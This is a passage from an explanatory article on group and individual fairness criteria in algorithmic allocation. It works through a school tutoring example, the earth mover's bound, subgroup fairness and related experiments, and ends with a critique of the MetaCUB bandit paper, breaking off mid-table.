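# Group fairness and individual fairness in algorithmic allocation, and the effect of group size

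## What do group fairness and individual fairness ask of an allocation?

Algorithmic allocation means using a computer model to help decide who receives a limited good or service: a loan, a training place, a unit of social housing. Research on the fairness of these decisions uses two main families of standards. Group fairness compares how groups of people fare, for instance whether women receive loans as often as men. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Computer scientists began with group measures in the mid-2000s, according to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019). *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the first recognisable individual measure in machine learning. Group measures remain more common in practice. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*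 (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who knows the decisions and the group memberships can calculate a group measure, whereas an individual standard needs some way to state how alike two people are.

Suppose a school district has 100 places in mathematics tutoring and 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. An allocation is a decision about who gets the places, and capacity is the number of places. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get a place. Its base rate is the share who actually have the quality the allocation is meant to select for, which here is need. A student needs tutoring if they would fail the exam without it. In group A, 150 students (one in six) need tutoring, and in group B, 50 (one in two) do, so 200 students need the 100 places. The district cannot observe need directly, so it predicts need from marks and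 attendance. For simplicity, assume that every tutored student passes.

### Criteria that compare groups

The most widely used criterion is equal selection rates, also known as statistical parity or demographic parity:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

If 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B compete for 100 places, statistical parity requires admitting 10 percent of each group, or 90 from A and 10 from B. Dwork and colleagues reject statistical parity as a general definition of fairness, but they acknowledge that when it holds, learning that a student has a place doesn't change the odds that the student belongs to either group. Features that stand in for group membership, such as a postcode, also cannot change each group's share of the places.

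Equal rates can serve groups unequally when need differs between them. Even if every place goes to a student who needs it, 90 of A's 150 needy students get tutoring (60 percent), but only 10 of B's 50 do (20 percent). Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, raise the same concern about housing for homeless people, where equal rates may not protect a group that starts out more vulnerable. Equal rates also don't determine who within each group gets the places. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that a decision maker could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. The district could give all ten of B's places to students who would have passed without tutoring,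 and the rates would still be equal.

Hardt and colleagues therefore look first at the people who truly have the quality in question. Equal opportunity holds when those people have the same chance in both groups:

P(selected | needs tutoring, A) = P(selected | needs tutoring, B)

If all 100 places go to needy students, half of the 200 needy students can have one. Equal opportunity then gives 75 places to A and 25 to B, with selection rates of 8.3 percent and 25 percent. In Hardt and colleagues' setting, which has no fixed capacity, a perfectly accurate decision always satisfies equal opportunity. Here, the district would need 200 places to make such a decision, one for every needy student. With only 100, equal opportunity determines how the two groups divide them.

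Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who lack the quality. Predictions are sometimes wrong, so suppose 84 places go to students who need them and 16 to students who do not. Equal opportunity requires 63 of the 84 to go to group A and 21 to group B, which is 42 percent of the needy students in each group. It does not constrain the other 16, so all of them could go to group B. Then 32 percent of the 50 students without need in group B would get a place, and none of the 750 in group A would. Equalized odds requires 15 of the 16 to go to group A and one to group B, which is 2 percent of each group's students without need.

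Even under this allocation, 81 percent of the 78 students selected from A needed the place, compared with 95 percent of the 22 selected from B. Predictive parity, another common group criterion, would require those shares to match. Conditional parity compares selection rates only among people who share some legitimate feature, such as a risk score. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) note in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* that conditional parity becomes equalized odds when that feature is the true outcome.

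The case for these error-rate criteria is partly about incentives. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as moving the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker. If a model predicts well for the 900 and badly for the 100, the district cannot use the model's full accuracy on the 900, so it has a reason to collect better information about group B.

### Measuring the gap

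Allocations rarely satisfy any of these criteria exactly, so in practice it matters how far they miss. The usual measure is the group gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates in percentage points. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one. Other measures compare the total units each group receives (here, places) or outcomes (here, the share of each group that passes the exam). The table compares three ways to split the 100 places, assuming that only needy students get them.

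| Places, A / B | Selection rates, A / B | Group gap | Difference in places | Needy students served, A / B | Exam pass rates, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 10% / 10% | 0 | 80 | 60% / 20% | 93.3% / 60% |
| 75 / 25 | 8.3% / 25% | 16.7 points | 50 | 50% / 50% | 91.7% / 75% |
| 60 / 40 | 6.7% / 40% | 33.3 points | 20 | 40% / 80% | 90% / 90% |

Exactly 900 students pass under every split, so the choice of split doesn't change the tutoring's total benefit. Going down the table, the gap in selection rates grows, the gap in places shrinks, and the gap in pass rates closes. Someone who tracked only selection rates would report that the district was becoming less fair.

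In 2018, for example, a committee of Los Angeles's homeless services authority reported that Black people were matched to housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. Jo and colleagues prove that equal allocation rates and equal outcomes can both hold only if the group with worse prospects gains more from the good than the other group does, by exactly enough to offset its worse start. The 90/10 split doesn't meet this condition, because tutoring raises each group's pass rate by 10 points and leaves B's 33-point disadvantage unchanged.

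The percentage-point gap between two groups' selection rates can also widen while the ratio moves closer to equality. Suppose a flawed model gives group A 95 places and group B 5. The selection rates are 10.6 and 5 percent, a gap of 5.6 points and an impact ratio of 0.47. The next year the district doubles its capacity, and A gets 188 places and B gets 12. The gap widens to 8.9 points, but the impact ratio rises to 0.57, which is closer to equality. The ratio of refusal rates moves away from equality, from 1.06 to 1.11 when B's rate is divided by A's. *Race and Mortality Revisited*, an article on health statistics, describes this as a general tendency. As an outcome becomes more or less common, the ratio for getting it and the ratio for missing it tend to move in opposite directions, one toward equality and the other away from it.

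*Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) works out when the difference between two rates and their ratio move in opposite directions. If both rates rise, their ratio moves toward equality if the ratio of the increases is closer to 1 than the starting ratio was. In the district, B gained 7 points and A gained 10.3, a ratio of 0.68 compared with a starting ratio of 0.47, so the ratio moved toward equality while the gap in points widened. The paper's real-world example is infant mortality in the United States, where the difference between the Black and white rates fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the relative gap (the difference divided by the white rate) rose from 0.64 to 1.07. The two measures can also differ sharply in tests of AI models. In *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text together, one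 model's rates of adverse healthcare decisions were 0.1 percent for Asian people and 0.9 percent for Black people, a difference of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine to one. Another model had a gender gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3, because both rates were high.

Because A has 900 people and B has 100, moving one place from A to B lowers A's selection rate by 0.11 points and raises B's by 1 point. Some measures, including one in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. On the 95/5 allocation, A is then 0.6 points above the overall rate and B is 5 points below it, because A makes up 90% of the population and largely determines the overall rate.

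### Groups within groups

A rule can pass all of these tests for the groups that are checked and still treat smaller groups terribly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly by race and, independently, by sex, and a rule that selects all the black men, all the white women and nobody else. The rule selects half the men, half the women, half the black people and half the white people, but no black women or white men. The paper calls this "fairness gerrymandering", after electoral districts that are drawn to look balanced but are not. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common fairness corrections often passed the tests for single attributes but failed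 them for combinations of attributes.

Their remedy, subgroup fairness, applies a group criterion to a very large family of subgroups at once. It cannot cover every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect rule is unfair to the set of people it misjudges. For selection rates the condition on each subgroup is:

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

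where γ is a tolerance that the auditor picks. The first factor is there because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. It also has a cost that the tutoring case makes plain. If the district gives group B nothing at all, B's violation is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If B made up half of the 1,000 applicants, shutting it out would score 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A tolerance of 0.02 catches the exclusion of 500 people and misses the exclusion of 100.

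Checking is hard as well. Kearns and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no efficient method can audit even simple families of subgroups, though ordinary learning algorithms often manage it on real data. (They use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, the shares of people without the quality who get selected anyway, which is not what Hardt and colleagues mean by it.)

### Three things called individual fairness

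If subgroups are made small enough, each contains one person, which is where individual fairness starts. It also responds to a weakness of group fairness. Dwork and colleagues describe cases where selection rates match across groups but the result is "blatantly unfair" to particular people. A firm might interview many minority candidates while taking little care to invite the best of them, then use their poor performance to justify not hiring from the group. Or a recruiter might look for talent among economics students, unaware that the most talented people in one community go into engineering, and so select the right number of people from that community but miss the most talented. A guarantee for each person is attractive because group totals cannot hide such cases. Researchers have since used the term "individual fairness" for three different requirements.

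**Similarity-based individual fairness** is the version of Dwork and colleagues. It presupposes a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that states how far apart two people are for the purpose of a given decision. If p(x) is person x's chance of getting a place, the rule is fair when, for every pair of people,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Dwork and colleagues let distances run from 0 to 1 and set L to 1, while Castelnovo and colleagues write the condition with a general constant L. The formula uses chances because a sharp cutoff gives opposite decisions to two people just either side of it. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a defensible metric is one of the hardest parts of the scheme. A shared rule needs no metric and gives people with the same features the same chance, whatever their group. This guarantee is much weaker, since other features may carry the information about group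 that the rule leaves out.

**Merit-based individual fairness** drops the metric and ranks people by true quality. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that one person have a higher chance than another only if that person is better qualified. It studies a decision maker, such as a lender, who learns who is qualified by choosing one applicant at a time and observing the outcome. A lender who already knew everyone's quality would satisfy the requirement by picking the best applicant. A lender who is still learning must treat applicants equally until confident about which is better. With k categories of applicant, the lender needs on the order of k³ rounds to start doing well, against about k without the requirement. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), extends the idea to choosing several people at once from a pool, with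 no reference to groups, which is closer to the district's situation.

**The inequality-index version** looks at who ended up with what. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, give each person a benefit score b: 1 if they got the decision they deserved, 2 if they got a place they did not deserve, 0 if they deserved one and missed out. An inequality index of the kind economists use for incomes then condenses the scores of all n people into one number:

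E = (1 / 2n) × Σ [(b / μ)² − 1]

where μ is the average score. E is zero when everyone's benefit is the same, and it rises as benefits spread out.

An example with two applicants shows how the three requirements differ. Dana scored 40 out of 100 on last year's test and would fail without tutoring. Eli scored 42 and would pass without it. One tutoring place is left. In this example, the distance between two students is the difference in their scores divided by 100, so Dana and Eli are 0.02 apart. L is 1, and the needier student counts as the better qualified.

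| Rule | Similarity-based | Merit-based | Inequality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana gets the place | Broken: the chances differ by 1 | Met | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Met | Met | 0.25 on average |
| Lottery with 49% for Dana, 51% for Eli | Met: the chances differ by 0.02 | Broken | 0.255 on average |

Giving Dana the place is ideal on the inequality index but grossly violates the similarity condition, which doesn't account for the fact that only one of these two near-identical students would fail. The tilted lottery satisfies the similarity condition but scores worse on the index. Speicher and colleagues criticize Dwork's definition for disregarding what people deserve. Under it, reversing every decision of a fair rule gives a rule that counts as equally fair, and so does treating everyone alike. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue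 that a proper individual standard should identify who was treated worse, and that any violation should leave finite evidence that a wronged person could point to, as Dana could point to Eli.

The index can also measure gaps between groups if each person's score is replaced with their group's average, and the result then depends on group size. In one example from Speicher and colleagues, two groups make up 70 and 30 percent of the people who do not merit selection, and the rule wrongly selects 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. The difference in error rates is 20 points whichever group has the higher rate, but the index is 0.06 when the larger group has it and 0.04 when the smaller one does.

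Binns imagines a hiring dispute that shows what each camp objects to in the other. An employer adjusts its model so that men and women get interviews at more equal rates. A man who loses his interview finds that women with very similar qualifications kept theirs, and asks why. Joseph and colleagues would side with him. They say that a lender does not discriminate merely because a less creditworthy population ends up with fewer loans, provided the lender never passes over an applicant for someone less creditworthy. People who favour group criteria consider that disparity unjust despite the justification. The size of the disparity that a similarity-based rule can leave depends on how far apart its metric places the two groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues warn that a metric built on features shaped by past inequality may carry that inequality into every consistent decision made with it.

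## When can one allocation be fair in both senses?

An allocation that gives every applicant the same chance of a place is always fair in both senses, because the groups' selection rates match and similar people are treated alike. Dwork and colleagues point out that such a rule is available for any similarity metric. But it ignores need. In the tutoring example, a lottery among all 1,000 applicants would give only about 20 of the 100 places to students who would otherwise fail, and 820 students would pass the exam instead of 900. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, leave constant and purely random rules out of their analysis for this reason, calling them "neither practical nor fair".

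A rule that takes need into account is a harder case. Dwork and colleagues worked out the largest gap between groups that such a rule can leave while still treating similar people similarly.

### The earth mover's bound

Their answer uses the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If group A's scores are a pile of earth spread along a line, and group B's scores are a second pile of the same weight, the earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn the first pile into the second. The piles weigh the same because each represents 100 percent of its group, whatever the group's size.

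Suppose group A has four students with need scores of 3, 4, 6 and 7, and group B has two, with scores of 5 and 7. Each B student is half of their group and each A student a quarter, so each B student pairs with two A students. Pairing the 5 with the 3 and the 4, and the 7 with the 6 and the 7, gives distances of 2, 1, 1 and 0, an average of 1. Pairing the 5 with the 6 and the 7, and the 7 with the 3 and the 4, gives an average of 2.5. No pairing averages less than 1, so the earth mover's distance between the groups is 1. Pairing in rank order always gives the smallest average when people differ only in a single score, but when they differ in several features, a computer has to search for the best pairing.

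The result is that under similarity-based individual fairness

|selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ L × W(A, B)

where W is the earth mover's distance, measured with the similarity metric, and L is the allowed slope, meaning the most that a person's chance may change per unit of distance. The proof is short. For the district's 900 A students and 100 B students it goes like this:

1. Pair every B student with nine A students, so that each A student appears exactly once. This makes 900 pairs.
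2. B's selection rate is the average chance of its 100 students. It is also the average chance of the B students across the 900 pairs, because each of them appears nine times. A's selection rate is the average chance of the A students across the same pairs.
3. The gap between the two rates is therefore the average, over the 900 pairs, of the difference between the two students' chances.
4. The fairness condition limits each of those differences to L times the distance between the two students. So the gap is at most L times the average distance across the pairs.
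5. This is true of every possible pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, which is the earth mover's distance.

When neither group's size is a multiple of the other's, the pairs have to use fractions of people, but the argument is the same.

Now suppose the district turns marks and attendance into a need score. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and B's average is 0.5 points higher than A's. Adding 0.5 to every A student's score turns A's distribution into B's, so the earth mover's distance is 0.5. It cannot be less, because the average has to move by 0.5. If a student's chance may rise by at most 0.2 per score point, the gap between the groups can be at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A slope of 0.4 would allow a gap of up to 20 percentage points, and a slope of 0.1 up to 5. A slope of zero gives every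 student the same chance, so there is no gap. Lowering the slope makes this kind of individual fairness stricter and also lowers the maximum gap between the groups.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that some rule satisfying the condition reaches the ceiling, as long as no two people are more than 1 apart on their scale. For the district, this would mean that no two students are more than 5 score points apart, since 5 points at 0.2 each take a student's chance from 0 to 100 percent. Nearly all pairs of students meet that requirement. A rule that raises the chance by the full 0.2 per point, centred between the two groups' averages, leaves a gap of 9.9 percentage points. But that rule selects about half of all applicants, and the district has places for a tenth. If the rule keeps the same slope but starts at a higher score, set so that 100 places are filled on average, the gap is about 6.5 percentage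 points.

The bound does not depend on group sizes, because each group's rate became an average at step 2. The ceiling would be 10 points whether B had ten students or ten thousand, as long as the spread of scores was the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, show something similar for any fixed rule. In their example, a model selects 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall selection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. They define a rule as satisfying statistical parity when its overall selection rate stays the same whatever the mix of groups. Similarity-based fairness has the same form in their account, but the change is a small one to one person's features instead of a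 change to the mix.

Group sizes can still matter in ways the formula leaves out. When one group grows, a district with a fixed number of places has to move its starting score, and the actual gap changes too, but never exceeds the ceiling. The formula also compares only chances, and the results of a draw can differ from them. If all 1,000 students have the same 10 percent chance, the draw will often give group B seven or thirteen places instead of ten, so a gap of 3 points would not be unusual.

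The condition used so far limits the difference between two people's chances in percentage points. This is weak protection when places are scarce, since chances of 1 and 5 percent are only 4 points apart even though one is five times the other. Dwork and colleagues also consider a version that limits the ratio between two people's chances of each outcome. The earth mover's bound also holds for that version, but they left open whether it is exact.

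### A small group in a low-scoring cluster

A ceiling is not much help if it is very high. Dwork and colleagues show this with a small group, S, which makes up 10 percent of a population. Everyone else belongs to T. The similarity metric sorts people by something like a credit score into a low cluster and a high cluster. People in the same cluster are very close to one another and very far from everyone in the other cluster. Nine-tenths of S is in the low cluster, along with the same number of people from T. As shares of the whole population, the proportions are:

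| | Low cluster | High cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| T | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| Everyone | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Suppose S is 10 percent of the population and T is the rest. A high cluster contains 90 percent of T and 10 percent of S, and a low cluster contains everyone else. The low cluster is then 18 percent of the population, and half of it is S. A lender advertises a good loan to everyone in the high cluster and a worse one to everyone in the low cluster. This rule satisfies the individual fairness condition because similar people see the same advertisement. But 90 percent of T sees the better offer and only 10 percent of S does, a gap of 80 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.11. If the distance between people is 0 within clusters and 1 between them, the earth mover's distance between S and T is 0.8, because 80 percent of S would have to move to the high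 cluster to match T. The gap is therefore the largest that the individual fairness condition allows.

The gap arises because 90 percent of S is in the low cluster, compared with 10 percent of T. Even if S were half the population, the gap would still be 80 points as long as those two percentages stayed the same.

Dwork and colleagues do not think the lender's rule is obviously unfair, since people better able to repay see the better offer. They are more worried about what else the condition would allow. A lender who wanted to avoid S could replace the low cluster's advertisement with a hostile message. The message would drive away nine-tenths of S but only a tenth of T, and the lender would still be treating similar people similarly.

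Requiring statistical parity as well would stop this, but it would also make credit scores irrelevant. Let l be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low cluster and h the chance in the high cluster. The rate for S is 0.9l + 0.1h, and the rate for T is 0.1l + 0.9h. These are equal only if l = h, so everyone must have the same chance. To avoid this, Dwork and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition between members of S and members of T, or adjusting the metric itself.

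The lottery is fair in both senses even when two groups have very different features. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, that individual and group fairness cannot both hold in that case. A large earth mover's distance means only that some of the rules that treat similar people similarly have a large gap.

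### Why useful rules run into conflict

A large distance can make it hard to satisfy both standards and stay accurate, and Xu and Strohmer give a precise version of this. They consider the correction that gives a model's predictions the same distribution in every group while changing them as little as possible, measured by squared differences. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the corrected predictions violate the slope condition for every choice of slope, unless the original predictions already satisfied statistical parity. The same is true of any partial correction that balances accuracy and parity efficiently.

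B's average need score is 0.5 points above A's. The smallest correction that makes the groups match adds 0.05 points to every A student's score and takes 0.45 points from every B student's. A's scores move less because A has nine times as many students, so shifting them adds more to the total correction. Take two students who both had a score of 1, one from each group. Their new scores are 1.05 and 0.55, but because their original scores were equal, the condition allows no difference between the new ones, whatever the slope. Benítez-Peña and colleagues trace the conflict to the same cause. They point out that if the predictions differ by group, a correction that removes the difference has to depend on group membership.

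More allocations can be fair in both senses under a looser form of individual fairness, which requires only that people within some distance ε of each other get results within δ of each other. This allows a difference even between people who look identical. The corrected need scores satisfy this condition whenever δ is at least 0.5 + ε. Xu and Strohmer prove that if ε is smaller than δ, at least some of the efficient compromises between accuracy and parity satisfy it, even when full parity does not. Whether the two standards are compatible therefore depends partly on whether individual fairness allows any difference between people who look identical.

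### What experiments find

These theorems don't establish how large the conflict is on real data. Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis from the University of Southampton, tested this on Adult, a standard data set in which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used age, years of education, weekly working hours, and capital gains and losses. Zhou removed sex from the data, then applied the disparate impact remover, which shifts each group's feature values to make the two groups' distributions look alike. The tool has a setting from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair), and Zhou trained a new model at each of 21 settings.

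Zhou measured group fairness by the gap in positive predictions between men and women. Zhou measured individual fairness by consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the people most like them on features other than sex. A score of 1 means everyone gets the same prediction as the people most like them. As the repair setting rose from 0 to about 0.6, the gap between women and men closed and consistency gradually fell. With race in place of sex, the two kinds of fairness also moved in opposite directions, though less smoothly.

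This is unsurprising given how the tool works. Men in the data work longer hours on average, so the repair has to treat the same number of hours differently for each sex. A man and a woman who both work 40 hours a week can end up with different values in the repaired data, and therefore different predictions.

Wu and colleagues also report from this thesis that consistency fell further when the earth mover's distance between the groups was larger, and was more likely to fall when the distance came from a difference in averages than from a difference in spread. They say this finding came from the Adult data, but Zhou found it in simulated data. Each simulated data set had 20,000 people and five features, and Zhou varied one feature at a time, changing either its average or its spread in each group. Parity improved in every case. The table gives consistency before and after repair at an overall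 distance of 0.2, and the distance at which repair began to reduce consistency.

| What differed between the groups | Consistency before | Consistency after | Repair lowers consistency from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a bell-shaped feature | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| Spread of a bell-shaped feature | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.225 |
| Average of a skewed feature | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Spread of a skewed feature | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

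So at the same distance, repair lowered consistency when the groups' averages differed and raised it when their spreads differed. When Zhou varied two features at once across 1,000 data sets, differences in spread alone never reduced consistency. One likely reason is that the model's predictions rise or fall steadily with each feature. If one group has a higher average, most of its members get higher predictions, and the repair has a large difference to remove. If the group is only more spread out, it has more people at both ends, and much of the effect on its predictions cancels out.

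Zhou also calculated the distances between groups in three widely used real data sets and found that most features differed mainly in their averages. The overall distance in Adult was 0.22 by sex and 0.11 by race. In COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, it was 0.29 by race. These distances are in the range where repair started to cause harm in the simulations, although Zhou cautions that no single distance counts as "large" in every case.

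Zhou also varied the advantaged group's share of the simulated population from 10 to 90 percent and reports that the results were not sensitive to this. The thesis mentions this only briefly, and the check concerns how repair affects consistency rather than how wide the group gap becomes.

Consistency is also a cruder standard than the slope condition. It compares yes-or-no predictions, so a rule with a sharp cutoff can score well even though it gives opposite predictions to people on either side of the cutoff. The experiment measures how closing a group gap affects individual fairness, whereas the earth mover's bound limits how large a gap can remain when individual fairness holds. A fall in consistency on Adult therefore fits the bound but does not test it.

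Newer experiments suggest that the trade-off depends heavily on the data and the method. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that on the Adult data set, improving statistical parity by a third reduced accuracy by 4 percent and consistency by 1 percent. On German, a data set of credit applicants, parity and consistency both improved by a third, while accuracy fell by 2 percent. On COMPAS, small improvements in either parity or consistency usually reduced accuracy by nearly a third, although a few solutions improved parity by up to a third with hardly any change in accuracy or consistency.

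### When individual unfairness limits group unfairness

In search rankings, individual fairness can directly limit group unfairness. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study search engines that rank people, such as job candidates or doctors, over a series of searches. People near the top of a ranking get more attention. The researchers consider a series of rankings fair to a person if the attention that person accumulates matches their accumulated relevance to the searches. They measure any mismatch with a divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Individual unfairness is the largest divergence for any person. Group unfairness is the largest divergence for any group, after averaging its members' attention and relevance.

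Their theorem states that group unfairness can never exceed individual unfairness. The simplest case uses the absolute difference between average attention and average relevance. If no member of a group is more than 5 units short of the attention they deserve, the group's average shortfall cannot be more than 5 units either. The theorem extends this to other divergences with the right properties:

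- The divergence between two sums is no larger than the sum of the separate divergences.
- Multiplying both quantities by a constant multiplies the divergence by a fixed power of that constant. (The last step of the proof needs this power to be at least 1.)
- The divergence is jointly convex and behaves predictably under averaging, so that mixing distributions does not create new differences.

The theorem also assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group and that the attention one person gets is independent of the attention others get. The second assumption is a simplification because only one person can be at the top of a ranking.

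Group unfairness can rise while individual unfairness falls, even when there is a cap on group unfairness. Balagopalan and colleagues reordered rankings to reduce individual unfairness and then measured both kinds. On a data set of about 6,200 doctors with online reviews, one version of their method cut individual unfairness by 70 percent and group unfairness by 62 percent. On one synthetic data set, the same version cut individual unfairness by 62 percent but raised group unfairness by 36 percent. This is consistent with the theorem, because group unfairness can start far below the cap and rise towards it. Neither the theorem nor the experiments therefore fully support the paper's comment that improving individual fairness "does not adversely affect group fairness".

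"Group unfairness" here compares each group's attention with that group's own relevance, not with another group's attention. Suppose that over a series of searches, members of one group average 6 units of relevance, members of another average 4, and everyone's attention exactly matches their relevance. Individual and group unfairness are both zero, yet the first group gets 50% more attention on average. If each person's attention could be off by up to 0.5 units, the gap in average attention could be anywhere from 1 to 3 units. In general, with this measure, the attention gap is at most the relevance gap plus twice the individual unfairness. Like the earth mover's bound, this bound allows a gap as large as the existing difference between the groups. That difference is measured in relevance scores here and in distances under the similarity metric for the earth mover's bound.

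## Where does the claim about much larger groups come from?

The earth mover's bound on disparity between groups does not depend on their sizes, and it falls as individual fairness gets stricter. A recent paper on allocation seems to contradict this. In *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback*, Almasi and Anahideh (2025) write that strict individual fairness "can inadvertently widen inter-group disparities due to scale effects" if one group far outnumbers another. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

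The sentence is in an appendix that explains why the paper's system protects groups and not individuals. The paper argues that regulators mostly judge allocations by group, for example with the four-fifths rule for hiring. It adds that individual fairness is hard to define when benefits arrive late, because two similar people may benefit at different times and the planner sees only part of each result when deciding. It gives the remark about larger groups as a further reason, but does not derive it, give an example or define "scale effects". It calls the phenomenon "well documented" and cites two papers.

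They also make the weaker claim that individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness. This is true, since the lender in Dwork and colleagues' example treated similar people alike and still left a gap of 80 points. Their claim about size needs separate support, which could come from their system, experiments or the papers they cite.

### How their system divides a budget

The system is called MetaCUB. It is a bandit, a method that learns which choices pay off by trying them and observing the results, as a gambler might with several slot machines. A planner has a fixed number of units of each resource, such as several types of financial aid, and hands them out over many rounds. People arrive and leave in cohorts. The benefit of each unit is spread over later rounds, and anyone who receives a resource has to wait before getting the same one again. MetaCUB works in five steps:

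1. A model learns from past data to predict each person's outcome, such as a grade average. The same model serves every group.
2. The upper level proposes a way to split the budget among racial groups, with a share for each pairing of group and resource. The shares may not add up to more than 1.
3. The system simulates the split by handing out resources at random within each group, and the model predicts the average outcome for each pairing. The score of the split is the sum, over all pairings, of share × average predicted outcome.
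4. The system tries more splits, favouring those with high scores and those with uncertain scores, and keeps the best one.
5. The lower level ranks the people in each group by predicted outcome plus a bonus for uncertainty. The top n get the resource, where n is the group's share multiplied by the group's size, rounded down.

Almasi and Anahideh say the upper level works under equity constraints, but its formulas only limit the sum of the shares. Because resources are handed out at random, a group's average predicted outcome hardly depends on its share, so the score is highest when the whole budget goes to the group with the highest average. If one group's predicted grades average 3.2 and another's 2.8, an even split scores 3.0 and giving everything to the first group scores 3.2. The formulas alone do not explain why the system's allocations came out balanced.

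The shares also change from fractions of the budget at the upper level to fractions of each group at the lower level, which multiplies them by group size. Suppose the school district gives each of its two groups a share of 0.5. If the shares are fractions of the budget, each group gets 50 tutoring places, and a student in B has nine times the chance of a student in A. If they are fractions of each group, A gets 450 places and B gets 50, so every student has the same chance, but the total is five times as many places as the district has.

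According to the paper, the lower level finds the "most responsive" people, but the formula ranks people by predicted outcome, not by how much the resource would help them. A student predicted to earn a 3.9 GPA with or without aid ranks above one whose predicted GPA would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 with aid.

MetaCUB does not satisfy similarity-based individual fairness either. One student can get the last place in their group while a nearly identical student in the same group gets none, and two identical students in different groups can face different cutoffs. Almasi and Anahideh say that the lower level could include an individual standard, unless the budget is too small to meet that standard and cover the groups.

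### What the lemma proves

The paper's theoretical result compares MetaCUB with a "flat" bandit, one that picks people without any group budgets. It defines disparity as the highest group's average outcome minus the lowest group's. The lemma is

disparity(MetaCUB) ≤ disparity(flat) − δ

where δ is positive and grows with the number of upper-level rounds and the accuracy of the model. The proof makes three assumptions:

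- MetaCUB selects every group in at least some fixed fraction of the rounds.
- As the rounds and the model's accuracy increase, each group's average outcome under MetaCUB approaches the best that group could achieve.
- The flat bandit neglects at least one group, whose share of the assignments shrinks towards zero, so that group stays below its best.

Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that the flat bandit neglects some group. The lemma would not apply to a flat bandit that treated every group reasonably well.

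The proof also has a gap. It goes from the claims that every group does at least as well under MetaCUB as under the flat bandit, and that the worst-off group does better, to the conclusion that the disparity shrinks. That conclusion follows only if the best-off group gains less than the worst-off group. For example, if the flat bandit produces average grades of 3.2 and 2.4 and MetaCUB produces 3.6 and 2.5, both groups gain, but the disparity grows from 0.8 to 1.1.

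When places are scarce, it is also unlikely that every group does at least as well. If the district gives all 100 places to needy students in group A, 94.4 percent of A and 50 percent of B pass the exam. Moving ten of those places to needy students in B changes the pass rates to 93.3 and 60 percent. The disparity falls from 44.4 to 33.3 points, as the lemma implies, but group A does worse. The proof therefore does not establish that group budgets reduce disparity, though they may well do so in many real cases.

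The lemma is irrelevant to the claim about larger groups because it does not involve group size, and the flat bandit does not have to treat similar people similarly.

### What the experiments compare

Almasi and Anahideh ran simulations on two data sets, averaging the results over 20 runs. One has 1,179 students from the Education Longitudinal Study, a US survey, with four types of financial aid as the resources and grade average as the outcome. The other comes from a job-training experiment, combined with a comparison group from a household survey, and the outcome is whether the person had a job in 1978. (The paper gives its size as 3,212 people in one place and 2,935 in another.)

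In some simulations, the planner saw the results of each allocation immediately, and in others the results arrived gradually. The table gives the figures for the student data with delayed results. Almasi and Anahideh describe each figure as the group's allocation rate divided by the overall mean, so 1 means that a group receives aid at the average rate.

| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Multiracial |
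|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| EXP3 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
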